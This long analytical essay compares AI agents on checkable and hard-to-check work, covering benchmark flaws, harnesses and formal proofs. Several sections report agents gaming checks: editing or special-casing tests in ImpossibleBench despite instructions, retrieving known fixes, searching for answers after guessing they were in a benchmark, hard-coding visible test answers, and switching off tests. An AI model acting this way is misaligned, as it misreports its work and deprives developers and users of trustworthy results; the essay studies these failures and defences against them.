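Two studies from August 2026 let us compare measurable and unmeasurable work within one field, AI safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

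*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give 50%, so the model covered a little over a third of the gap between guessing and human performance. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

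With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even the best model in August was barely distinguishable from chance. The small sample also makes the November results weak evidence that newer models have got worse. The gap to 77% is harder to explain by chance.

But people agree with the labels only about three-quarters of the time, so the labels are partly a matter of judgment, and some of the models' "errors" are choices that a competent researcher might defend. In the study of ten failures, by contrast, anyone could measure whether a method worked.

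The agents in that study also had an easier job because people had already decided which failures were worth reducing and how to measure them. Deciding what is worth working on is close to what *TASTE* tests. The agents did better than the 28 people at the part of the job that was scored, but this does not show that they were better safety researchers.

### Eyesight, context and training

Some checkable work is also very hard for agents. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) found that models had horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes on science questions, competition mathematics and programming, and that these horizons doubled every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate.

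The computer-use tests in that comparison, OSWorld and WebArena, also have programs that check the results, so a lack of automatic checks can't explain the gap. Poor vision probably explains more of it. Errors in visual perception also caused most of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and they may have contributed to Fable 5.1's crowded chart. An agent that can't see that its labels overlap will make bad graphics even if it has good design judgment.

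How well agents do a task also depends on where developers direct their training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have deliberately worked on these fields, which suit reinforcement learning. Epoch warns that progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up in the same way.

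Progress did not speed up on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems. A program scores the results, so they are as easy to check as those of the other three tests. But the models work without outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that way of working. This suggests that a check helps mainly when developers use it for training, although Epoch had only about a year of earlier data on this test, so it could have missed a change.

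Benchmarks also differ from jobs in how much context workers have. The people whose times METR uses know as little about a task beforehand as a new employee would. If an experienced engineer can do in 30 minutes what takes a newcomer two hours, an agent with a two-hour horizon on METR's scale can replace only half an hour of that engineer's time. Researchers at OpenAI know their own code well, so some of the gap between METR's horizons and OpenAI's may come from whose time they measure. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result rather than only whether the code passes its tests.

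To isolate the effect of checkability, researchers would have to give the same agents pairs of tasks that match in length, context, visual demands and training effort, and differ only in whether a program can score them. None of these studies did that. Epoch's comparison of different tasks within one workplace, where the same judges apply the same standard of quality, probably comes closest. Even there, coding differs from graphic design in nearly every other way.

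### Is the gap growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which it changes society will depend more on people and organisations than on capability. Epoch found faster progress in programming and mathematics, which fits the gap they describe.

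The Remote Labor Index seems to contradict it. On Hilton's curve, an agent's time horizon is proportional to its odds of success, the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. Scores on the index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in a little over a year, so the odds doubled about every 2.6 months. If the end point is instead the 21% that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored, the odds doubled about every 3.7 months. Both rates are at least as fast as the four-month doubling in METR's original chart. This rough calculation uses only two dates and assumes that freelance projects follow the same curve as METR's software tasks.

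Whether the gap is growing also depends on how you measure it. Suppose agents have a horizon of two hours on checkable work and three minutes on work that is hard to check, and both double every four months. After a year, the horizons are 16 hours and 24 minutes. The ratio is still 40 to 1, and hard-to-check work is still 21 months behind, but the difference has grown from just under two hours to more than 15. An employer who wants to hand over a full day's work would see the gap widen, because agents could now do a day of checkable work but far less than a day of the other kind.

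Percentage scores can make the gap between coding and harder tasks seem to shrink even if coding ability is still improving faster, because models that get nearly everything right on a coding test have little room to raise their score. On freelance projects, the score rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, but an agent scoring 41.3% still falls short of the professional on most projects.

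## When does passing the check fail to mean the work is good?

Agents score higher on coding than on freelance work, perhaps partly because a test suite is easier to satisfy than a client. A repair to the login page can pass its tests and still be bad, for very different reasons.

**The tests may leave out something that matters.** Suppose the agent copies the same password check into eleven places, using variable names like "x2" and "tmp". The code works, but the tests don't measure how hard it is to maintain. The next programmer who changes the login rules will have to find all eleven copies.

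**The tests may give the wrong result even for the behavior they cover.** If the only new test tries an empty password, a repair that still lets in anyone who types a single space will pass. Tests can also reject a correct repair, for example by requiring an error message with wording that the bug report never mentioned.

**The agent may exploit the tests.** If a test fails because the code accepts an empty password, the agent can edit the test to expect that. The tests then pass, but the code still accepts an empty password.

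Each problem needs a different remedy. A better test would catch the single space, but no number of tests will make the code readable, and an agent that can edit one test can also edit a better one. It isn't always clear which problem you have, because code that handles only the inputs in the tests may come from an agent that was gaming the tests or from one that misunderstood the bug.

### What reviewers make of code that passes

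METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scoring with human review of the same code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, without seeing the tests that the projects' programmers had written. It passed those tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks. The projects could not have adopted any of these attempts without substantial further work.

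Only four of those 15 attempts passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do what the task required. Apart from that last fault, attempts that passed had about as many problems as attempts that failed, so passing seemed to be a poor guide to the quality of the rest of the work. But four attempts is a tiny sample, and both projects have stricter standards than most software.

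METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a larger study with better judges. Four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five AI models had written for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had accepted, and nobody told them who had written each patch.

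The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much such decisions vary. Even after METR adjusted for this, the reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the check. Some of the rejected patches were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the bug.

Code quality seems to lag behind function, but it does improve. Claude Opus 4 got hardly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its rejected patches now failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. Scores from maintainers rose about ten points a year more slowly than scores from tests, but the difference was not statistically significant when METR counted only the models that led the field at their release.

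The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and the agents had one attempt with no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. But METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents.

### The trouble with SWE-bench

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to fix an earlier benchmark. Experts reviewed 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

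Most of these faults made the tests reject good work. One test required a function with a particular name that the problem description never gave. Another covered three bugs when the description mentioned only one. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so if the rest are sound, a model that solved all of them would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its written reasoning used knowledge of a later version of the software. When prompted, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, so they must have seen this material in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro.

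OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Again, many tests were too strict, but some were too weak. Human reviewers thought 9.4% of the tasks had tests that would let an incomplete repair through, while a review by AI agents and a researcher put the figure at 4.1%.

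The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of that score come from broken tasks. Some of those points may be due to weak tests and others to copied answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

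METR's maintainers, however, looked at failed patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where they would have accepted a patch that the tests rejected, which suggests that tests seldom reject good work. Both findings can be true, since a patch can work and still be unfit to merge, and 27 problems is a small sample.

Neither benchmark is now a good measure of how well a leading model programs. They are probably still useful for comparing methods that use the same model, such as making one attempt versus four, because many of the faults affect both methods similarly.

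### Tasks that only cheating can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures exploitation by changing the tests in existing programming benchmarks so that no honest solution can pass. In one version, a single test expects a wrong result, such as 7 not being a prime number. In the other, two tests require incompatible results for the same input. The researchers told the models to follow the written description and to stop and explain if the tests were flawed.

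On tasks from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of those with one wrong test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. The 54% is stronger evidence of cheating, because one wrong test could be mistaken for what the developer wanted, but no legitimate solution can pass two tests that contradict each other. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that detected a test and returned the result needed to pass it.

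GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of short exercises with one wrong test, but how often it cheated depended heavily on the instructions. On short exercises with contradictory tests, it cheated on 92% under one of the looser instructions and 1% under the strictest. On the larger tasks, its cheating fell from 54% to 9% when it could stop and flag a problem for a person. The same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less.

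Newer models still cheat on impossible tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's own evaluations, reports cheating rates of 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview and 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 on impossible coding problems. Telling the models not to cheat lowered the rates to 20.0% and 37.5%. Anthropic's tasks differed from those used to test GPT-5, so we can't tell from these figures whether models have improved since then.

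### Looking up the answer

When a task is possible, agents often take the less blatant shortcut of looking for the existing fix. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain of Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, reports on 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro. An AI auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the known fix, mostly from the web. When Cursor cut off web access and removed the projects' histories, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

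By these figures, Opus 4.8 looked up the answer to about 55% of all the tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points when it couldn't look answers up, so it could probably have solved most of those bugs by itself. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than a point.

It's debatable whether this is cheating. A programmer who finds that someone has already fixed a bug would be foolish not to use the fix, and a customer might be pleased with the shortcut. But it spoils a benchmark meant to measure problem solving, and it spoils training in the same way.

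Much depends on whether anyone has told the agent not to do it. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, ran three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual with and without an instruction to build the solution independently. The same three models then judged every attempt, including their own, by majority vote. The table shows the results for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, as percentages of all attempts:

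| Told to work independently? | Internet access? | Solved | Tried a shortcut | Solved with a shortcut's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 89.6% | 90.1% | 72.1% |
| No | No | 76.9% | 91.0% | 26.3% |
| Yes | Yes | 76.9% | 13.8% | 5.7% |
| Yes | No | 79.0% | 13.2% | 6.6% |

The instruction lowered the score by the same amount as cutting off internet access, and it was far better at stopping the model from trying to take shortcuts. Some shortcuts still worked without internet access, probably because Ludwig and colleagues also counted writing code from memory of the real repair, which no sandbox can prevent. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of original tasks, all three models also often looked for shortcuts, but these helped solve the task in at most 7.7% of attempts.

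*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, November 2026) tested nine models on 20 hard tasks that are in no public benchmark. The environment was sealed and contained no answers, but nearly every model searched for them, mostly on the hardest tasks. Some models reasoned that they were probably in a benchmark and kept searching. Gui defines this behavior broadly and counts some searches of system folders that an honest programmer might also make.

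Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception. The task reasonably called for its only flagged search, even though the same model had looked up many answers in Cursor's study. The two studies differed in their tasks, instructions and web access, so it's hard to say which difference mattered. Jain noticed, though, that models tried to cheat more often when told to keep working without stopping.

### Why more training can make it worse

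A developer who trains a model against a fixed set of tests rewards whatever passes them. Suppose an agent's honest repairs pass half the time, while editing the test always works, and the agent edits the test in only 1% of its attempts. The developer repeatedly trains it to imitate those of its own attempts that passed. Each round doubles the odds that an attempt cheats. If honest repairs get no better, the results look like this:

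| Rounds of training | Attempts that edit the test | Attempts that pass | Attempts that really fix the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 51% | 50% |
| 3 | 7% | 54% | 46% |
| 7 | 56% | 78% | 22% |
| 10 | 91% | 96% | 4% |

The score nearly doubles while the agent becomes almost useless. In practice, honest repairs would also improve, and if they always passed, editing the test would bring no advantage. But the advantage is much bigger on hard tasks. If honest repairs pass only one time in a hundred, half of all attempts will edit the test after a single round.

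That would explain why models in Gui's study searched for answers mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui thinks they learned this in training environments that leaked the answer, which is plausible, but Gui only observed finished models and couldn't test it. Scale's contract project is more direct evidence of the mechanism, because one judge's score rose during training while a stricter judge's score fell.

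The gap can also widen without cheating, because agents put their effort into whatever the tests reward. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programs to build, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features but not a second set that combined them. For a database, the visible tests might separately check joining two tables and grouping rows, while a hidden test checks both in one query.

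Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. Giving agents more rounds to improve their programs didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only stored the answers to the visible tests.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong. An agent that builds two features that don't work together may just have done a poor job. Weaker models had larger gaps, which also fits a lack of skill. But the cause makes little difference to the person who ordered the database.

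### Making the check harder to fool

In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests from agents reduced successful cheating to almost nothing, but it also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks because the agents lost useful feedback. Letting agents read the tests but not change them kept most of that feedback and prevented cheating well for models that cheated mainly by editing the tests. Hiding tests can become less effective if a developer uses them as the reward in training, because the model can gradually learn what they accept without ever reading them.

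Combining checks helps if they miss different errors. If tests accept 10% of wrong repairs, a reviewer accepts 30%, and their errors are independent, only 3% get past both. If the reviewer accepts every wrong repair that the tests accept, the second check adds nothing. In METR's time-horizon runs, models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious attempts, and then several people review them.

Models can also assess parts of the work that tests don't cover, such as whether an agent changed files it had no reason to change. In Zhong and colleagues' study, models that read a record of each attempt caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on short exercises but only 42 to 65% on the larger tasks, where catching it matters more. Ludwig and colleagues' panel of judges agreed with people 87.8% of the time about whether an agent had tried a shortcut.

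Benchmarks have started to grade quality as well. FrontierCode combines hidden tests with a rubric and a search for known bad patterns in the code. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 led on FrontierCode's hardest tasks with 29.3%, compared with 13.4% for Opus 4.8. The low scores may reflect hard tasks as much as strict grading.

People can check a random sample of the work. If 5% of accepted repairs have a fault that a reviewer would notice, reading 60 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.5% do, the chance is 26%. Spot checks are therefore likely to reveal common faults but can easily miss a rare, serious one. They are most useful when developers keep the results out of the reward, so that training doesn't teach the model to produce work that merely looks good to reviewers.

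### What a proof settles

A formal proof covers every input in its range, including the ones nobody thought to test. Such proofs used to take a huge amount of work. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries in a project with its partner Theorem (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). In some cases Claude had to fix bugs in the library first, because a security property can't be proved for code that violates it.

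The proofs of one library for RISC-V chips show that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. But the proofs don't cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs, and a library with no memory errors can still give wrong answers.

Whether a program that passes the check is good therefore depends on the specification. Suppose the specification for the login page requires only that nobody can log in with an empty password. A page that rejects every login satisfies it. Adding a requirement that anyone with the right password can log in rules out that page, but the specification still doesn't cover the mobile app. The models that Tan trained to write verified programs exploited gaps like these.

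The requirement that a program never make a memory error is relatively easy to state because it means much the same for every program. But each login page or payroll system has its own requirements, and somebody has to write them down exactly. That can be hard even in mathematics. Tan mentions a project in which expert mathematicians needed a month just to translate the statement of one key theorem into Lean. As proofs get easier to produce, more of the work will probably go into deciding what to prove.

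### How far code counts as verifiable

Code gets better automatic feedback than almost any other kind of work, but that feedback covers only part of what makes code good. People have to judge whether others can maintain the program and whether it is the program they needed, and sometimes they can't tell until months later.

What the check misses matters more for some jobs than for others. If a script will run once and nobody will read it again, correct output may be enough. For a library that hundreds of people maintain, METR's results suggest that passing the tests is about half of what acceptance requires.

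Passing the visible tests also tends to be weaker evidence of good work when the program is large. In *SpecBench*, the largest gap between visible and hidden tests was 21 points for programs of under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs of over 25,000 lines, so at least one of the larger programs passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Size is only a loose guide, since some small programs also had large gaps. But the number of ways parts can interact grows much faster than the number of parts, and a developer can't write a test for every interaction. A small repair in a well-tested project is therefore much closer to being fully checkable than a whole new program.

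Imperfect code can still save work. In its 2025 study, METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of the agent's attempts ready to merge, compared with the 1.3 hours the original programmers took. That would save almost half the time. But the tasks came from METR's earlier trial, in which experienced programmers worked more slowly when they used AI.

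## Is the advantage due to narrow scope, to feedback or to the model?

Tests miss a lot, but agents are still better at repairing a login page than at improving a jeweller's marketing. The repair has several advantages at once. It leaves fewer sensible things to do at each step, and its tests reveal many mistakes. AI companies have also trained models on huge numbers of similar repairs, and programmers have built harnesses for this kind of work. Any of these could explain the better results, but they make different predictions:

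| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Fewer choices per step | Taking options away from an agent helps even if nothing checks its work |
| Better error detection | A good check also helps on broad tasks, and narrow tasks without one stay unreliable |
| More training on such tasks | Models do badly on unfamiliar tasks, even ones that are just as easy to check |
| A better harness | The same model does better in the better harness, and so do other models |

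More than one of narrow scope, feedback and the model can contribute to the advantage. Few studies change only one of them, so most of the evidence doesn't separate their effects.

### Taking one agent apart

Leni is an agent that does office work for companies, such as editing spreadsheets. In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, Dastidar (2026) tried to measure how much each part of Leni contributes to its reliability. Dastidar works for the company that built Leni and says so in the paper.

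The company ran Leni on three benchmarks. SpreadsheetBench Verified has 400 spreadsheet tasks in which every cell of the answer must be right. BullshitBench has 100 questions that rest on made-up premises, which Leni should reject. The third was GAIA, the set of questions for general assistants.

| Benchmark | Base model | Leni |
|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench Verified | 80.25% | 91.25% |
| BullshitBench (with Claude Opus 4.6) | 87% | 97% |
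| GAIA | about 60% | 75.2% |

The base scores are weak points of comparison. The spreadsheet score comes from a public leaderboard, where Claude Opus 4.6 had only a three-line prompt, and the GAIA score is an internal estimate. The company also once reported a GAIA score of 77.6% for Leni, which counted the best of several runs on some questions. Dastidar found and corrected the error.

On the spreadsheets, better instructions and the software around the model added 9.5 of the 11 points, and a separate verification step added the other 1.5. On GAIA, having one model plan and others carry out the steps added about ten points, sending each step to a suitable model added about four, and verification added about one. Leni's small specialist models handle the verification and some of the routing.

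In the verification step for spreadsheets, a server recalculates all the formulas, and a specialist model compares the results with the request. If the specialist model finds a problem, Claude Opus 4.6 tries to fix it. Of the 397 spreadsheets that went through this step, 40 contained errors. The verifier caught eight of them (20%), and the agent repaired six of those (75%). The verifier raised no false alarms.

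A verifier that catches 20% of errors wrongly accepts the other 80%, a rate that was hardly better than no check in the 50-step example. The 1.5-point gain therefore measures the value of a weak check. If the verifier had caught all 40 errors and the agent had repaired the same share of those caught, the step would have corrected 30 spreadsheets instead of six and added 7.5 points.

Some of the other 9.5 points may also come from feedback, because the model could run code while it worked and was instructed to validate its own output. Dastidar's result is good evidence that adding a verifier to the end of a process can achieve little, but it doesn't show that feedback matters less than structure.

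The company also tried having Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the spreadsheets, do the comparison itself. The number of rescued spreadsheets fell from six to two. Dastidar concludes that an independent observer is important, which is plausible, but chance could easily produce a difference this small. The company did not test a different large model as the observer, so the specialist's advantage might come from its training rather than its independence.

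### A deployment narrowed on purpose

Spotify uses coding agents to make changes across thousands of software components. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes an agent whose one job is to turn a written request into a code change. It can read the relevant code, edit files and run checks. Other software handles writing the requests, talking to users and publishing the change.

The checks format, build and test the code. The software chooses them based on the project's files, so the agent doesn't have to identify the build system. When a check fails, the agent receives only the most relevant error messages. All the relevant checks must pass before the agent can propose a change to the project's programmers.

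A model judge then compares the change with the original request. Spotify added it because some agents made changes nobody had asked for, such as reorganising code or switching off unreliable tests. The judge rejects about a quarter of sessions. The agent corrects its work in about half of those, so roughly one session in eight never passes. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge's accuracy, so nobody knows how many rejections were right.

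Narrow scope and feedback support each other in this design. A judge can easily tell that switching off a test goes beyond a request to update a library, but it would have much more trouble deciding what goes beyond "improve our software". The rejections also show that limiting an agent's tools doesn't keep it within its task, because an agent that can edit files can edit the wrong ones.

Spotify believes that giving its agents less flexibility makes them more predictable, and reports that without the feedback loops they often produced code that didn't work. It doesn't give success rates with and without the restrictions, so its experience is better evidence for the whole setup than for any one part.

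### Swapping the harness

Researchers can measure how much a harness contributes by keeping the model fixed and changing the harness. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified and repeated many of the runs unchanged. One harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line. The other two, Claude Code and OpenCode, add special tools for searching and editing files, longer instructions and automatic summaries of the history.

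No harness was consistently best. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning the same harness. Four of the models also ran on the other tasks, where Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points. The choice of model mattered far more, with scores in Claude Code ranging from about 70% to 95% across models.

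Liu and Han also tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a newer model than the one in Leni, on SpreadsheetBench Verified. It scored between 87.0% and 88.8% in these three general coding harnesses, which have no specialist verifier or software built for spreadsheets. Leni scored only a few points higher.

But harnesses can matter a great deal on other tasks. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. The table shows two models on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

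| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57% | 49% |
| PI | 30% | 60% |

Claude solved 17 fewer tasks in the PI harness than in OpenHands, too large a difference to be due to chance, while GPT-6 Astra solved seven more. A harness that is better overall should help both models, so the results seem to depend more on how well the harness suits the model.

Much of the fit depends on feedback. The PI harness doesn't stop a command that runs forever unless the model sets a time limit. In 34 runs on two of the benchmarks, the agent waited for a final command that never finished, with no signal that anything was wrong. GPT-6 Astra usually set its own limits. Li and colleagues also examined 192 failures that the harness did report to the model. In 133 of them, the model responded by diagnosing the problem or making a specific repair, and it resolved 116 of those. The models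 could mostly fix errors they were shown, so it mattered whether the harness reported them.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Model* that OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent also depends on the kind of task. On bug repairs, that advantage shrank from about six points with an older Qwen model to 2.7 with a newer one. When agents built whole programs from scratch, the strongest models gained the most from OpenCode. Qwen3.7-Max scored 51.7% with it and 42.9% with mini-SWE-agent.

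Components were then added to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. Subagents with jobs specific to the benchmark raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 5.9 points, while general ones, such as a "code generation" subagent, lowered it. The gain may come from the narrower roles, but it may also come from better checking, since one of the three specific subagents compared the new program's behavior with the original's and another reviewed the work before submission.

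Testing different harnesses with the same model doesn't fully separate the harness's effect from the model's, because developers train models inside harnesses. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, 2026) found that training made a model's preferences specific to the harness it trained in. Some new harnesses looked worse with the old model but gave better results after further training. Swapping harnesses can therefore make a good one look bad just because the model wasn't trained in it.

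An older experiment gives a rough idea of how much training adds. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues trained small question-answering agents, including a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. That model got 12% of the questions in three sets right when answering directly, 21% in their harness, and 38% after reinforcement learning in the same harness. For these agents, training on checkable answers added about twice as much as the harness did. On a slightly larger collection of questions, the trained model also beat an untrained one with 32 billion parameters, by 44% to 41%.

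### General models against specialised systems

A narrow design can help a weak model. Agentless, a system for repairing bugs, takes the model through a fixed sequence of steps. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, GPT-4o solved 38.8% of bug reports with Agentless and 23.2% with SWE-agent, which lets the model choose its own steps. Later models scored much higher than GPT-4o without a fixed sequence. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. These scores come from different teams, so small differences mean little, but the improvement since GPT-4o is large.

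OpenAI made a more direct comparison in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, the company gave its o1 model extra training on programming and a hand-built contest strategy. The resulting system, o1-ioi, wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. It then grouped them by their outputs, much as AlphaCode had done, and ranked the groups to choose 50 programs to submit. It scored 213 points, whereas choosing at random would have scored 156.

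The later o3 model scored 395.64 on the same problems, enough for a gold medal, without the hand-built strategy. Researchers generated about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that the model had spent the most computation on. Ratings on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, show what each part of the specialised system had contributed:

| System | Rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
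| With extra training on programming | 1807 |
| Also discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| With the full hand-built strategy | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points, and more than half of that came from discarding programs that failed the public tests. The more elaborate parts of the strategy added only 122 points. The general model then scored 510 points higher than the specialised system.

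This is strong evidence against hand-built strategies but not against feedback. o3 ran its own programs on the public tests, and when a problem was hard to check, it often wrote a second, slower but simpler solution and compared the two programs' answers. Without being told to, it built a verifier much like the one engineers had designed for o1-ioi.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to specialisation, because o3 also had far more training than o1. Specialised systems are still being built, and specialising can improve an existing model when a better one isn't available. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* applies lessons from a more general pipeline to a model and selection process built specifically for the 2026 Olympiad.

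### Broad tasks that a program can check

Long mathematical proofs help separate "narrow" from "checkable". The best-known case is the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit, even if the motion starts smoothly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

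The task had a precise goal but was otherwise broad. Mathematicians had failed to solve it for about 90 years, so nobody knew beforehand which steps a solution would require. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message each other, and they sent 2.7 million messages. If agents succeeded mainly because they had few choices at each step, they should have had almost no chance at this task.

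However, a program could check the result. The announcement caused controversy, but Quanta Magazine reported that the check in Lean gave mathematicians confidence that the proof was correct.

Lean doesn't seem to have guided the search, though. By OpenAI's account, the agents found the proof, and GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and check a formal version. That check can help people decide whether to trust the proof, but it came too late to help the agents find it. They must have relied on other feedback, such as the results of running code and each other's criticism, or on what the model had already learned.

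People also narrowed the search as it went on. OpenAI started with all the open Millennium Prize problems and some easier ones. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also passed useful ideas between groups. The result therefore doesn't show that an agent can succeed with a broad goal and no help, and one success among several problems is little evidence of how often such a search works.

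In another project, which Claude Fable 5.2 later repeated, Anthropic had agents write a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents had a proof checker throughout, but their first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together well.

They succeeded after they switched to Prove2Me, a platform that maps the theorems still to prove and how they depend on each other. Over 11 days, dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems, an average of about 440 lines per theorem. The platform split one enormous task into many small ones, each with its own check, much as Kanwat recommends. This was possible partly because the agents could follow a proof that mathematicians had already worked out.

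Automatic proof checking isn't always necessary. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that a general-purpose model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and outside mathematicians checked the result. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or built software to guide its search for proofs, so the most likely explanation for the success is the model itself. Earlier training on checkable problems may have helped make the model that good, but OpenAI doesn't describe the training in enough detail to tell.

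### Does practice on checkable tasks carry over?

If training on mathematics and code also makes models better at open-ended work, the gap between the two kinds of work may matter less over time. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested this by training copies of a small Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies practised mathematics problems, and a program checked their answers. Others practised open-ended conversation, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored their replies. The table shows results on a set of mathematics problems and on two tests of open-ended conversation:

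| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics with a checking program | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics made the model much better at conversation, so skills carry over. But its AlpacaEval score was only about half that of the model trained on conversation. More checkable material didn't seem to help. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval.

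Training on conversation improved a model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, even though the reward model was never given a correct answer. These gains therefore did not require checkable rewards. Checkable rewards did have a small advantage on the hardest competition problems, where the model trained on mathematics scored 14.3% and the one trained on conversation scored 11.7%.

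These models were small and gave single replies, and their training was short. The starting model had not yet learned to hold a conversation, so some of its improvement may come simply from learning to give a proper answer. Another model graded the conversations, and it may share some of the reward model's preferences. Yin and colleagues provide evidence of partial transfer, but they can't show whether an agent that practises repairing software will get better at running a marketing campaign. The rising scores on freelance projects could come from such transfer or from direct training on that kind of work.

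### Does scoping still pay as models improve?

Splitting a task into smaller parts is a common way to narrow an agent's work, but it can make the agent do worse. In their survey of long-running agents, Chen and colleagues report that harnesses that divide tasks more finely aren't always better. The instructions for a step may not match what the agent finds when it reaches that step. How finely to divide a task therefore depends on how predictable it is. The million-step puzzle suited extreme division because the researchers knew every step in advance, whereas a programmer looking for the cause of a bug doesn't know what the steps will be.

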